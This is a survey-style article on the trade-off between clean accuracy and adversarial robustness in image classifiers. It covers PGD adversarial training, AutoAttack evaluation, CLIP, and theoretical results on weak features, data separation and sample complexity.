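# The trade-off between robustness and generalisation in adversarial training

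## What adversarial training does and how its costs are measured

Adversarial training teaches a machine-learning model, most often an image classifier, to give the right answer even when someone has tampered with its input. During training, an algorithm makes the small change to each image that most raises the model's error, and the model learns from the altered image and its correct label. The method dates from the mid-2010s and has outlasted most rival defences, many of which failed against later attacks.

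Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a wide neural network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network labelled 95.2% of unaltered test images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. In return, adversarially trained networks keep more of their accuracy under attack. When Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) attacked both kinds of network in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, the ordinary network's accuracy fell from 95.01% to 0.00%, while the adversarially trained network's fell from 87.25% to 45.84%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, adversarial training reduced accuracy on unaltered images by more, from 78.84% to 59.87%.

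Adversarial training can lower accuracy on unaltered images, which is surprising. The altered images look the same to a person and keep their labels, so training on them resembles data augmentation, the common practice of adding cropped or flipped copies of the training images, which usually raises accuracy. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) started from the view that adversarial training is the "ultimate" augmentation and tested it on training sets of growing size. With few images, adversarial training raised accuracy on unaltered test images, most clearly for the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset. As the training set grew, the benefit shrank and then became a loss, which remained even when every training batch included some unaltered images.

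### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported that a barely perceptible change could make a network misclassify an image, and that the same change could fool a second network trained on different images. The survey *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the usual example, a photograph of a panda that a network labels a gibbon.

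In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained why a change too small to see can have a large effect on a simple model, one that multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every value by a tiny amount ε, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative, the total rises by ε times n times the average absolute value of the weights. An image has many values, so these small shifts add up to a large change in the output. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST, where a network with no defence misclassified 89.4% of adversarial images. Training with random noise left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise, while training on adversarial examples cut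 it to 17.9%.

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. Image files usually store each pixel as three numbers (red, green and blue) from 0 to 255. Researchers rescale these to run from 0 to 1, so one step becomes 1/255. A budget of 4/255 lets the attacker change each number by at most four steps. A red value of 120 can become anything from 116 to 124, and a value of 2 can become anything from 0 to 6, because values in a valid image can't go below 0. A common input size for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, is 224 by 224 pixels. An image of that size has 150,528 such numbers, and the attacker may change all of them at once.

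This measure, the size of the largest single change, is called the ℓ∞ norm. The main alternative, the ℓ2 norm, is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust models with ordinary ones, lists the usual budgets for CIFAR-10 as 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows a shift of about 2.3 brightness steps in every number if the attacker spreads it evenly, or half the brightness range if the attacker changes only one number. Using the full ℓ∞ budget on every number gives a change with an ℓ2 length of 1.74. Each budget therefore allows changes that the other forbids, and robustness scores with different norms or different values of ε are not comparable.

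### One training step

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small, the loss L being a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average *worst-case* loss small:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, y its label and δ the attacker's change. The inner maximum is the attack, the outer minimum is the training. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so practitioners approximate it with projected gradient descent, or PGD. PGD-k means an attack of k steps, each of the form

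$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x} L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which brings any value that has strayed outside the budget back to its edge. One training step then runs as follows.

1. Take a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Hold the weights fixed. Start each image at a random point within the budget and run PGD-k to find a perturbation that raises the loss.
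3. Compute the loss on the perturbed images, with the original labels.
4. Update the weights to lower that loss, and go on to the next batch.

Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2 with ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale. They had two reasons to trust this crude approximation of the worst perturbation. First, when they restarted PGD 100,000 times on the same image, the runs ended at different perturbations with very similar losses. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that a much worse perturbation is hard to find by following gradients. Second, Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, states that the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for these networks, but the adversarial loss fell steadily in their experiments. Small networks that could learn the ordinary task gave every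 image the same label when trained adversarially.

The inner loop makes adversarial training slow because each PGD step needs a full forward and backward pass through the network, about as much work as an ordinary weight update. Training with PGD-k therefore takes roughly k + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. In the CIFAR-10 comparison of Shafahi and colleagues, ordinary training took 780 minutes and PGD-7 training took 5,418. Their shortcut, which uses one backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation, took 785 minutes and reached similar robustness. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, returned to a single attack step from a random starting point and, with other speed-ups, trained a CIFAR-10 model to 45% accuracy under PGD in six minutes. Such shortcuts are fragile. When the single step started from the unaltered image instead, the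 model reached 85.18% accuracy on unaltered images and 0.00% under PGD.

Adversarial training multiplies the compute needed for training, which is already enormous for a large model. This largely explains the appeal of adversarial fine-tuning, which takes a model that has already had ordinary training and adds a short adversarial phase.

### Four kinds of accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when an attacker may change each image within a stated limit. The attacker may leave an image unchanged, so true robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. Robust errors include the images the model misclassifies without an attack and those it misclassifies only under attack. Out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy, with no attacker, on data from a different source than the training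 data, such as drawings for a model trained only on photographs. Zero-shot accuracy is accuracy on a task for which the model received the class names but no training examples. Researchers also attack models on out-of-distribution data and zero-shot tasks, so a single experiment may report clean and robust versions of each.

The cost of robustness should be measured against a matched clean control, a model with the same architecture, data and training schedule but trained without attacks. Comparing a robust model with the best published score on the same dataset mixes the effect of adversarial training with differences in architecture, a problem that *VanillaBench* points out in its own leaderboard statistics.

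### Why weak attacks flatter a model

Clean accuracy can be counted directly, but robust accuracy is estimated by attacking the model, and the estimate can only err on the high side because an attack may miss harmful perturbations that exist. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network fell from 56.1% against a one-step attack to 50.0% against PGD-7 and 45.8% against PGD-20, which use more steps. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) even found models that were more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, which would be impossible under a true worst-case attack. Their one-step attack used the correct label to build each perturbation, and did so predictably enough that the models had learned to infer the label from the perturbation.

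Running PGD for more steps does not fix the problem. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced PGD's failures to three causes. First, its step size is fixed, and the results depend heavily on the value chosen. Second, the gradient of its usual loss, cross-entropy, shrinks towards zero when the model is very confident. Multiplying all of a model's output scores by a large constant changes none of its decisions, but it can make the gradient round to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Third, most evaluations used only PGD or a weaker related attack, so any defence that made PGD fail appeared robust.

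AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that shorten their steps when progress stalls and resume from the best point so far. One uses cross-entropy as its loss, and the other uses a ratio of differences between output scores, which stays the same when the scores are rescaled. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change to the image that alters the model's decision. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and needs no gradients. An image counts as misclassified if any of the four attacks succeeds on it.

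Croce and Hein ran the set of attacks on 49 published models, excluding defences that involve randomness. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one model, by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight. For the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, it fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%. For one rival defence, it fell from a reported 31.4% to zero, whereas PGD with cross-entropy loss alone would have given 89.48%.

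The choice of attack still matters among recent models. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports scores for a group of ImageNet classifiers on the same 1,000 images at 4/255. One classifier is more accurate than another under PGD-100 (48.4% against 46.0%) but less accurate under AutoAttack (42.4% against 43.1%). Gaps this small on 1,000 images could be due to chance, but they show that a ranking by PGD alone is unreliable. Two other models in the group have the same clean accuracy, 75.3%, but AutoAttack accuracies of 38.8% and 47.0%, so the trade-off is not the same for every architecture and training recipe.

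Even an AutoAttack score is only an upper limit on true robustness. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses it for the standard public leaderboard, but also invites outsiders to submit attacks tailored to a particular model, especially where AutoAttack flags a score as suspiciously high.

### CLIP and classification without examples

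Much of the recent work on the trade-off concerns CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into vectors (lists of numbers) in one shared space. Training takes a batch of N image–text pairs and compares every image with every text, which gives N × N pairings, of which N are real. The contrastive loss rewards high similarity, measured by the angle between the vectors, for the real pairs and low similarity for the others. Each batch had 32,768 pairs, so the model had to match each image to its own text from among tens of thousands.

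To classify an image with CLIP, a user writes each class name into a sentence such as "A photo of a dog." and passes the sentences through the text encoder. The image is assigned the class whose sentence vector is nearest to its own vector. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way without using any of the dataset's 1.28 million labelled training examples. This matched the original ResNet-50, an image network trained on those examples. Better prompts, averaged over 80 templates, added almost five percentage points. The method depends on image vectors staying aligned with text vectors, and a short round of adversarial training on a small dataset can disturb that alignment and greatly reduce CLIP's accuracy on other datasets.

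### Three meanings of "generalisation"

In its oldest sense, generalisation means doing well on new samples from the same source as the training data. Robust accuracy can fail to generalise in this sense. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, describe *robust overfitting*, in which robust accuracy on test images begins to fall while training continues. They reduced it by combining data augmentation with averaging the model's weights over the course of training.

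In work on CLIP, "generalisation" mostly means generalisation to other data, which Radford and colleagues note can involve either a new task or a new style of image. A zero-shot test on reading house numbers from street photographs shows whether the model can do a new task. A zero-shot test on CIFAR-10 mainly shows whether it handles a different style of image, because CLIP was trained on many images of the same everyday objects. The meaning of "robust" also varies. When Radford and colleagues call CLIP more robust than ImageNet classifiers of equal accuracy, they are referring to changes of dataset with no attacker involved.

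Generalisation to unseen attacks is a separate question. An unseen attack may search more effectively within the same budget, use a larger ε or another norm, or make a change that no norm captures well, such as a small rotation. Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet model on one-step attacks and found that these attacks barely reduced its accuracy, which was 74.0% at ε = 4 on the 0–255 scale. An iterated version of the same attack, with the same ε, reduced it to 7.5%. Adversarial training had lowered the model's clean accuracy by only 0.8 points, but it provided little robustness to the iterated attack.

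## When the data themselves set accuracy against robustness

More training images, a larger network or a better algorithm might recover some of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training. In some classification problems, none of these would help, because the most accurate way to classify the data is also easy to attack. Tsipras and colleagues constructed such a problem, in which clean and robust accuracy conflict even if the exact distribution of the data is known and no training set is needed.

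### One strong feature and many weak ones

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1.

With p = 0.95, d = 400 and η = 0.15, the strong feature alone gives the right label 95% of the time. The sign of a single weak feature is right only 56% of the time, but averaging all 400 cancels most of the noise. The average has mean 0.15y and standard deviation 0.05, so its mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero and its sign is right about 99.9% of the time.

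Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to ε = 0.3, twice η. Subtracting 0.3y from each weak feature moves its mean from 0.15y to −0.15y, and the sign of the average is then right only about 0.1% of the time. A change of 0.3 cannot flip the sign of the strong feature, whose value is +1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only it scores 95% with or without an attack.

By Tsipras and colleagues' theorem, every classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has

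$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta \qquad \text{whenever } \epsilon \ge 2\eta.$$

With p = 0.95 the limit is 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. The worked example respects the limit and, for the strong feature, meets it exactly:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the attack | Theorem's limit |
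|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% | 2.6% |
| Most accurate combination of all features | 99.95% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The factor of 19 is the ratio of 95% to 5%, the shares of inputs on which the strong feature is right and wrong. The attack gives the weak features exactly the distribution they would have under the opposite label, so they show no sign of tampering. When the strong feature points to one label and the weak features come from the distribution of the other, no classifier can tell whether the input is clean or attacked. On clean data this happens when the strong feature is wrong, 5% of the time, and the classifier should follow the weak features. Under attack it happens when the strong feature is right, 95% of the time, and the classifier should follow the strong one. If it follows the strong feature in a share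 s of these cases, it loses 0.05s of clean accuracy and gains 0.95s of robust accuracy.

This argument does not depend on the number of training examples. In *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, Kumano (2026) reports that adversarially pre-trained transformers also lose clean accuracy, even with unlimited data.

Tsipras and colleagues also proved that if the weak features are slightly stronger (η at least 4/√d, or 0.2 here), ordinary training gives a linear classifier more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives the weak features zero weight, and clean and robust accuracy both equal p. They saw a similar pattern when they trained linear classifiers to separate handwritten fives from sevens. The ordinary classifier put weight even on pixels that barely correlated with the label,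 while the adversarially trained one gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation.

The conflict depends on the size of the budget. With ε = 0.05 in the worked example, the attacker can only reduce the mean of the weak features from 0.15 to 0.10, and their average is still right 97.7% of the time, more often than the strong feature. Real networks also lose more clean accuracy as the budget grows. In Tsipras and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, clean accuracy was 92.20% after ordinary training and 89.64%, 86.54% and 79.57% after adversarial training at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. On MNIST, adversarial training at ε = 0.1 did not reduce clean accuracy (99.36%, against 99.31% after ordinary training), but training at ε = 0.3 reduced it to 97.37%. These results fit the model, though other causes could produce the same pattern.

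### Non-robust features in photographs

The model matters for image classification only if photographs contain something like its weak features. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, set out to show that photographs do. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With labels y of ±1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero when an attacker makes y·f(x) as small as the budget allows. A non-robust feature is useful but not robust. In the worked example, the attack lowers the average for a weak feature from 0.15 to −0.15, and for the strong feature from 0.9 to 0.6.

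Nobody can list the features of a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to filter them, starting with an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. For each training image x, they took another training image at random and adjusted its pixels until the network's last hidden layer responded to it almost as it did to x. They then gave the adjusted image x's label. The new image should contain the features that the robust network uses for x, while anything else comes from an unrelated picture and has no systematic connection with the label. As a control, they built a second dataset in the same way from an ordinary network. They then trained new networks on both datasets without attacks and tested them on the original CIFAR-10 test images against ℓ2 attacks.

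| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, images built from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images built from the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing the images alone gave an ordinarily trained network considerable robustness, though much less than adversarial training gives. The control rules out the image-building procedure as the cause. The results also held for networks with a different architecture from the network used to build the images, so the images were not simply encoding that network's weights.

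In their other experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether a network could learn to classify from non-robust features alone. They took each training image, chose a wrong class for it, and added a small perturbation (at most 0.5 in ℓ2) that made an ordinary network predict that class. They then relabelled the image with the wrong class. To a person, the new dataset looks mislabelled, with cats marked as dogs and ships as trucks. A new network trained on it still classified 63.3% of the original CIFAR-10 test images correctly when the wrong classes were chosen at random. On a version of ImageNet reduced to nine groups of animals, the figure was 87.9%.

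The random version has a weakness, because the perturbation may also add a little robust information about the new class to the image. Ilyas and colleagues cite Gabriel Goh's finding that this leakage can account for a small amount of accuracy. When they repeated the experiment with perturbations from a robust network, the new network still reached 25.2% on CIFAR-10, against 10% for guessing. They also ran a version whose result leakage can't explain, in which every image received the label of the next class in a fixed order. Robust features are then consistently paired with the wrong label, so a network that relied on them would score close to zero on the real test set. The network scored 43.7%, compared with 5.8% when the perturbations came from a robust network.

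These experiments are strong evidence that CIFAR-10 contains non-robust features that help classify new images, and that ordinary networks learn them. They also help explain why one perturbation can fool several networks. Among five architectures, those that learned best from the mislabelled images were also fooled most often by transferred attacks. However, not every adversarial example relies on such features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge a set of perturbations that fool a network but from which no good classifier can be learned.

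The experiments do not show that a robust classifier must be less accurate. A dataset can contain non-robust features alongside robust ones that are sufficient by themselves for accurate classification. Ilyas and colleagues describe such a case, in which ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile boundary and robust training finds one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Researchers disagree mainly about whether photographs are like this.

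### Whether an accurate and robust classifier exists

If two images of different classes are at most 2ε apart, an attacker who can move each image by up to ε can turn both into the same picture, so no classifier can be right about both under attack. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how close images of different classes come in four datasets, including SVHN, which consists of house numbers photographed from the street. They used the ℓ∞ norm and pixel values from 0 to 1.

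| Dataset | Usual ε | 2ε | Closest pair within training set | Closest pair between test and training sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The SVHN figures leave out three of the 73,257 examples: a duplicate with conflicting labels and a very noisy image. Restricted ImageNet had a similar handful of exceptions. Everywhere else, the closest pair was more than 2ε apart.

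Yang and colleagues then proved that when classes are separated in this way, a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and robust. Suppose that any two inputs of different classes are at least 2r apart, and that the classifier assigns each input to the class with the closest member. An attacker who moves an input by less than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so the classifier's answer doesn't change. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. In their view, the model of Tsipras and colleagues does not describe real images, because its classes overlap. Its weak features follow normal distributions, which are unbounded, so any combination of them can occur with either label.

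The measurements do not support such a broad conclusion. Suppose a dataset were drawn from the worked example above and measured in the same way. For two inputs with opposite labels, the difference in any one weak feature has mean 0.3 and variance 2, and its absolute value is below 2ε = 0.6 about a third of the time. The inputs lie within 0.6 of each other only if this holds for all 400 weak features, which has a probability of less than 1 in 10¹⁹⁰. A dataset of any practical size would therefore pass the separation test, even though, by the theorem, no classifier can be both accurate and robust on new inputs. In high dimensions, separation within a sample is weak evidence against overlap in the underlying distribution.

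Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured datasets, not the underlying distribution. Any conclusion about the distribution requires assuming that the samples represent everything it can produce. Their measurements refute the simpler idea that benchmark images of different classes lie within reach of the same attack. A classifier exists that correctly classifies every image in these datasets under attack, but it may perform poorly on other images.

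Their training experiments give more direct evidence that part of the loss in accuracy is avoidable. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified about 93% of its training images correctly under PGD-10, but only 43.5% of test images. On SVHN, adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, raised clean accuracy after adversarial training from 91.68% to 93.05% and robust accuracy from 54.17% to 57.90%. Because both rose, the data cannot have been forcing a trade-off between them at the point these networks had reached. Clean accuracy was still below the 95.85% that ordinary training gave.

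Human vision is another argument that a classifier can be both accurate and robust. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, reasons that people seem to classify images robustly, so robust classifiers exist and the difficulty must lie elsewhere. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this objection, replying that people score lower than the best networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use fragile features that people ignore. Human vision would then resemble the strong feature in the model, which is robust but slightly less accurate than the data allow.

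Nakkiran locates the cost in classifiers that are too simple. In his first example, each of n features equals the label y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49. A linear classifier that adds them up is almost always right when n is large. An attacker with ε = 0.5 defeats it easily, because the features favour the correct label by only 0.02 on average, and each can be shifted by 0.5. Among classifiers that add up some subset of the features, he proved that

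$$\text{robust error} + (\text{clean error})^{\gamma} \ge 1$$

for a constant γ that does not depend on n. As the clean error approaches zero, the robust error approaches one. Yet a slightly more complex classifier escapes the trade-off entirely. It first rounds every feature to the nearer of +1 and −1, which undoes the attack, and then adds them up.

Rounding fixes the problem with little computation, so Nakkiran gives another example in which robustness requires far more. One feature contains the answer as a tiny number that an attacker can erase. The other features also determine the answer, but only through a function that takes exponential time to compute. A simple classifier can use the tiny number to achieve perfect accuracy, while a robust one has to compute the function.

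Nakkiran's examples show that trained networks can trade accuracy for robustness even when the data do not require it. They do not contradict the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, which applies to every classifier, however complex. In Nakkiran's first example, a feature value of 0.5 can only come from an attack, and a sufficiently complex classifier can correct it. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the altered weak features look exactly like genuine ones from the other class, so no classifier can correct them. Nobody knows how much of the accuracy loss on photographs comes from limited classifiers and how much from the data. Limited capacity probably accounts for some of it, since Mądry and colleagues' small networks failed only under adversarial training.

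### What counts as a robust error

*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022), by Pang and colleagues, traces part of the conflict to the usual definition of robust error, which compares the model's answer on the altered image with the label of the original. Suppose that an image has a 90% chance of being a cat and a neighbouring image, within the budget, has a 60% chance. A model that reports exactly these probabilities is as accurate as possible, but the usual definition penalises it for changing its answer. When the true probabilities change between images in this way, a model that reports them is not the optimal robust model. Pang and colleagues call this a paradox and consider it an essential reason for the trade-off.

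Their alternative, the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), still searches for the worst image within the budget, but compares the model's predicted probabilities for that image with the true probabilities for the same image. A model whose predicted probabilities are correct for every image then has both the lowest possible robust error and the lowest possible clean error, so the objective no longer sets accuracy against robustness.

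The redefinition helps if the old objective was forcing models to give the same answer for images that really do differ. It does not protect against the attack in the worked example, where the most accurate classifier has 99.95% clean accuracy and under 1% accuracy under attack. That classifier is optimal under the self-consistent standard because an altered input really does look like a typical member of the other class, but the operator still gets the wrong label. Where the true label is certain and stays the same throughout the perturbation budget, as in the usual example of a panda that remains a panda, the two definitions agree, so the new one does not remove any trade-off.

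### How far a small budget moves the decision boundary

Morris, Murray and Stinson (October 2026) study the conflict through the shape of the classifier in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*. They treat a two-class classifier as a region of the input space, with every point inside it assigned to the first class. The region can be arbitrarily complicated, which removes the obstacle that Nakkiran identified. They compare the region that minimises robust error for a budget ε with the Bayes classifier, which has the highest possible clean accuracy and is the region where the first class is more likely than the second.

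They measure geometric accuracy by the Hausdorff distance, the furthest that any point of either region lies from the other region, within a bounded part of the space. They prove that this distance is at most a constant times √ε if the boundary of the Bayes classifier may have corners, and a constant times ε if it is smooth. Their examples indicate that these rates cannot be improved. Earlier work by Morris and Murray gave a rate of ε to the power 1/(d + 2), where d is the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image and a budget ε of 8/255, that expression equals 0.999, so the earlier rate hardly shrank with the budget.

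The new theorem shows that, for a fixed problem that meets its conditions, the best robust classifier approaches the most accurate one as the budget shrinks. The weak-feature example behaved similarly when ε fell from 0.3 to 0.05. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers all classifiers, although Morris and colleagues present it as a result about linear ones, so a more flexible classifier would not avoid it. The two results are consistent because Morris and colleagues require data with continuous densities, whereas the strong feature in the example takes only two values. The constant in their theorem also depends on the data, so a particular budget can still be large for a particular problem.

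Their assumptions also differ from those of Yang and colleagues. They assume that the two classes overlap at the boundary and that one class becomes clearly more likely than the other farther from it. Geometric accuracy also differs from clean accuracy, because moving the boundary a short distance can lower clean accuracy slightly or substantially, depending on how many images lie near it.

For photographs, the guarantee is still too loose to use. The exponent of ε doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, d, but in the smooth case the constant grows in proportion to d, which is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. Morris and colleagues' extension of the theorem to finite training sets requires at least on the order of ε to the power −Cd examples, with C between 1.5 and 3. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, that is more than 10⁶⁹⁰⁰ images.

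## When there is too little data to learn a robust classifier

A training set may contain too little information to find an accurate and robust classifier, even when one exists. Results on CIFAR-10 suggest that this happens. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie et al., 2019) describes an adversarially trained network that correctly classifies 100% of its training images under attack, but only 45.8% of attacked test images. The network had enough capacity to be robust on its training images, so a weak architecture does not explain its errors on new ones.

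### Why robustness takes more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) formalised this idea in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each of the d features has mean yθᵢ and normal noise with standard deviation σ, which grows in proportion to d^(1/4). The vector θ has length √d, so its entries are typically about 1 in size. The learner has to estimate θ from examples. Like the weak features of Tsipras and colleagues, these features are individually unreliable. But the attacker's budget is now only a fraction of their means, so an attack weakens them without reversing them. Anyone who knew θ could classify almost perfectly under attack.

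For 99% clean accuracy, one example is enough with high probability. The learner multiplies the example's values by its label and uses the results as weights. For robust accuracy, averaging n examples in this way works once n reaches a constant times ε²√d, for budgets up to a quarter. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no algorithm, however clever, does much better than guessing under attack if

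$$n \le c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d}$$

for a constant c. The two limits differ only by constants and the slowly growing log d, so the number of examples needed grows roughly as √d.

Suppose each input has 10,000 features, with means of +1 or −1 times the label and a standard deviation of σ = 5. If a linear classifier learns its weights from one training example, the weighted sum for a new input has a mean of 10,000 on the correct side of zero and a standard deviation of about 2,600, so its sign is almost always right. But the weights are mostly noise, and their average size is about 4, compared with 1 without noise. An attacker who can change each feature by ε = 0.5 can shift every feature against its weight and move the sum by about 20,300, twice its mean. Averaging more training examples reduces the noise in the weights, so the same attack moves the sum less.

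| Training examples | Average size of a weight | Mean of the sum after the attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.07 | −10,300 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| 5 | 1.96 | 200 | over 99.9% | 56% |
| 10 | 1.51 | 2,500 | over 99.9% | 99.6% |
| θ known exactly | 1 | 5,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With 100 million features and σ = 50, one example still gives over 99.9% clean accuracy, but averaging needs about 475 examples to reach even 50% robust accuracy. That is a hundred times as many examples as in the smaller problem, which has one ten-thousandth as many features. A better algorithm might need fewer examples, but still more than a handful. If the entries of θ are drawn from a normal distribution, the bound of Schmidt and colleagues implies that any algorithm given 15 examples in this larger problem misclassifies at least 49.5% of attacked inputs on average.

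The proof relies on the difference between θ and the learner's best estimate of it. After n examples, the learner can predict only that a new positive input will come from a normal distribution centred on that estimate, and a negative one from the same distribution centred on minus the estimate. With few noisy examples, every entry of the estimate is close to zero, although the true entries are not. If no entry exceeds ε in magnitude, the attacker can subtract the whole estimate from positive inputs and add it to negative ones. This makes the two predicted distributions identical, so the training examples no longer help to tell the classes apart. The perturbations do not depend on which classifier the learner chose, so one perturbation per class works against every classifier.

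The gap depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied features that are always +1 or −1. With these, one example is enough for robust accuracy too, if the classifier first rounds each feature, as in Nakkiran's example. A linear classifier can't round, so it again needs a number of examples that grows roughly as √d. Pixels in MNIST are nearly all black or white, and adding a similar rounding step to the network greatly reduced the number of images it needed. On CIFAR-10, the step made no significant difference.

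Schmidt and colleagues then trained networks on subsets of real datasets. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. This greater need for data explains why robust accuracy is low on small datasets. It doesn't yet explain why adversarial training lowers *clean* accuracy, since training on correctly labelled perturbed images ought only to add information.

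### How a correct label can raise clean error

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) uses linear regression to show that adding information can do harm. Suppose the correct answer is a weighted sum of three inputs, with true weights (1, 0, 1). The training set has a single point, (0, 0, 1), whose answer is 1. Infinitely many sets of weights fit this point, and the learner takes the one with the smallest sum of squares, (0, 0, 1). Only the first of these weights is wrong; it should be 1. Similarly, many settings of a large neural network's weights fit the training data, and the training method determines which one is learned.

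Now we add (1, 1, 0), a perturbed copy of the point, whose correct answer is also 1. The first two weights must add up to 1, and the smallest pair that does so is ½ and ½. This improves the first weight, but the second, which was right, is now wrong by ½.

Whether the extra point helps depends on how much each input varies in ordinary data. If the inputs vary independently around zero, the clean error is the sum of each input's variance times the squared mistake in its weight. With variances of 1 and 10 for the first two inputs, the extra point raises the error from 1 × 1² = 1 to 1 × ¼ + 10 × ¼ = 2.75, even though its label is correct. This happens because the learner keeps all weights small without regard to variance, while a mistake in the second weight adds ten times as much error as an equal mistake in the first. If both variances were 1, the extra point would halve the error. A third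 independent training point would determine all three weights and remove the error.

The 2019 paper illustrates the same effect with a staircase function that is flat around each whole number. Nearly all inputs are whole numbers, and a few lie slightly to either side. With 40 examples, ordinary training finds a straight line that is nearly right for most inputs. Adversarial training has to keep the curve flat around every example, and it produces a jagged staircase that is wrong on any step without an example. With 25,000 examples, every step has an example, and the adversarially trained curve is more accurate. If the true function is a flat line instead, adversarial training helps at every sample size, because the robust answer is also the simple one.

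Robust self-training, which several groups proposed in 2019, uses unlabelled data to repair the mismatch:

1. Train an ordinary model on the labelled data.
2. Use its predictions to label a large set of unlabelled inputs.
3. Train a new model adversarially on both sets.

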